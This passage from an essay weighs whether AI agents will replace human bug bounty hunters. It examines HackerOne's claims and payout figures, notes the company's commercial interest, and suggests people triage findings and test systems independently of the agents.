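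Sprague (2026) similarly argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that organisations relying on the same few models will share the same blind spots. Sprague wants each check to come from "a different model, a different method or a different mind". In the interview with Zorz, Sprague adds that people are better at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. In HackerOne's own survey, 72% of researchers called such flaws their fastest-growing category.

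HackerOne, like Bugcrowd, makes its money from programmes that pay human hackers, so it benefits if customers believe this. Its evidence is also weak. Sprague cites payouts of more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, about a quarter more than a year earlier, as a sign that demand for people is growing. But many of the hackers paid now use AI, and customers have opened more systems to testing. The payouts do not show whether an agent working alone would have found the same flaws. OpenAI and Google have the opposite interest, since they sell the models that would replace some of this work.

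HackerOne's figures on repairs are more useful because they suggest where people might help most. According to Sprague, HackerOne's customers cut the time they took to fix critical flaws by about 70% in a year, but the backlog grew because discoveries increased even faster. Much of the delay came from confirming that a flaw was real and deciding how urgent it was. An organisation in that position may benefit more from a person who can judge which findings matter than from another agent that searches for flaws, which would mostly add to the backlog.

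Someone who only sorts an agent's findings will get little practice at searching. An organisation could have a few people attack each major version of the system before they see any of the agents' results. This would keep up their skills and show whether people still find anything that the agents miss.
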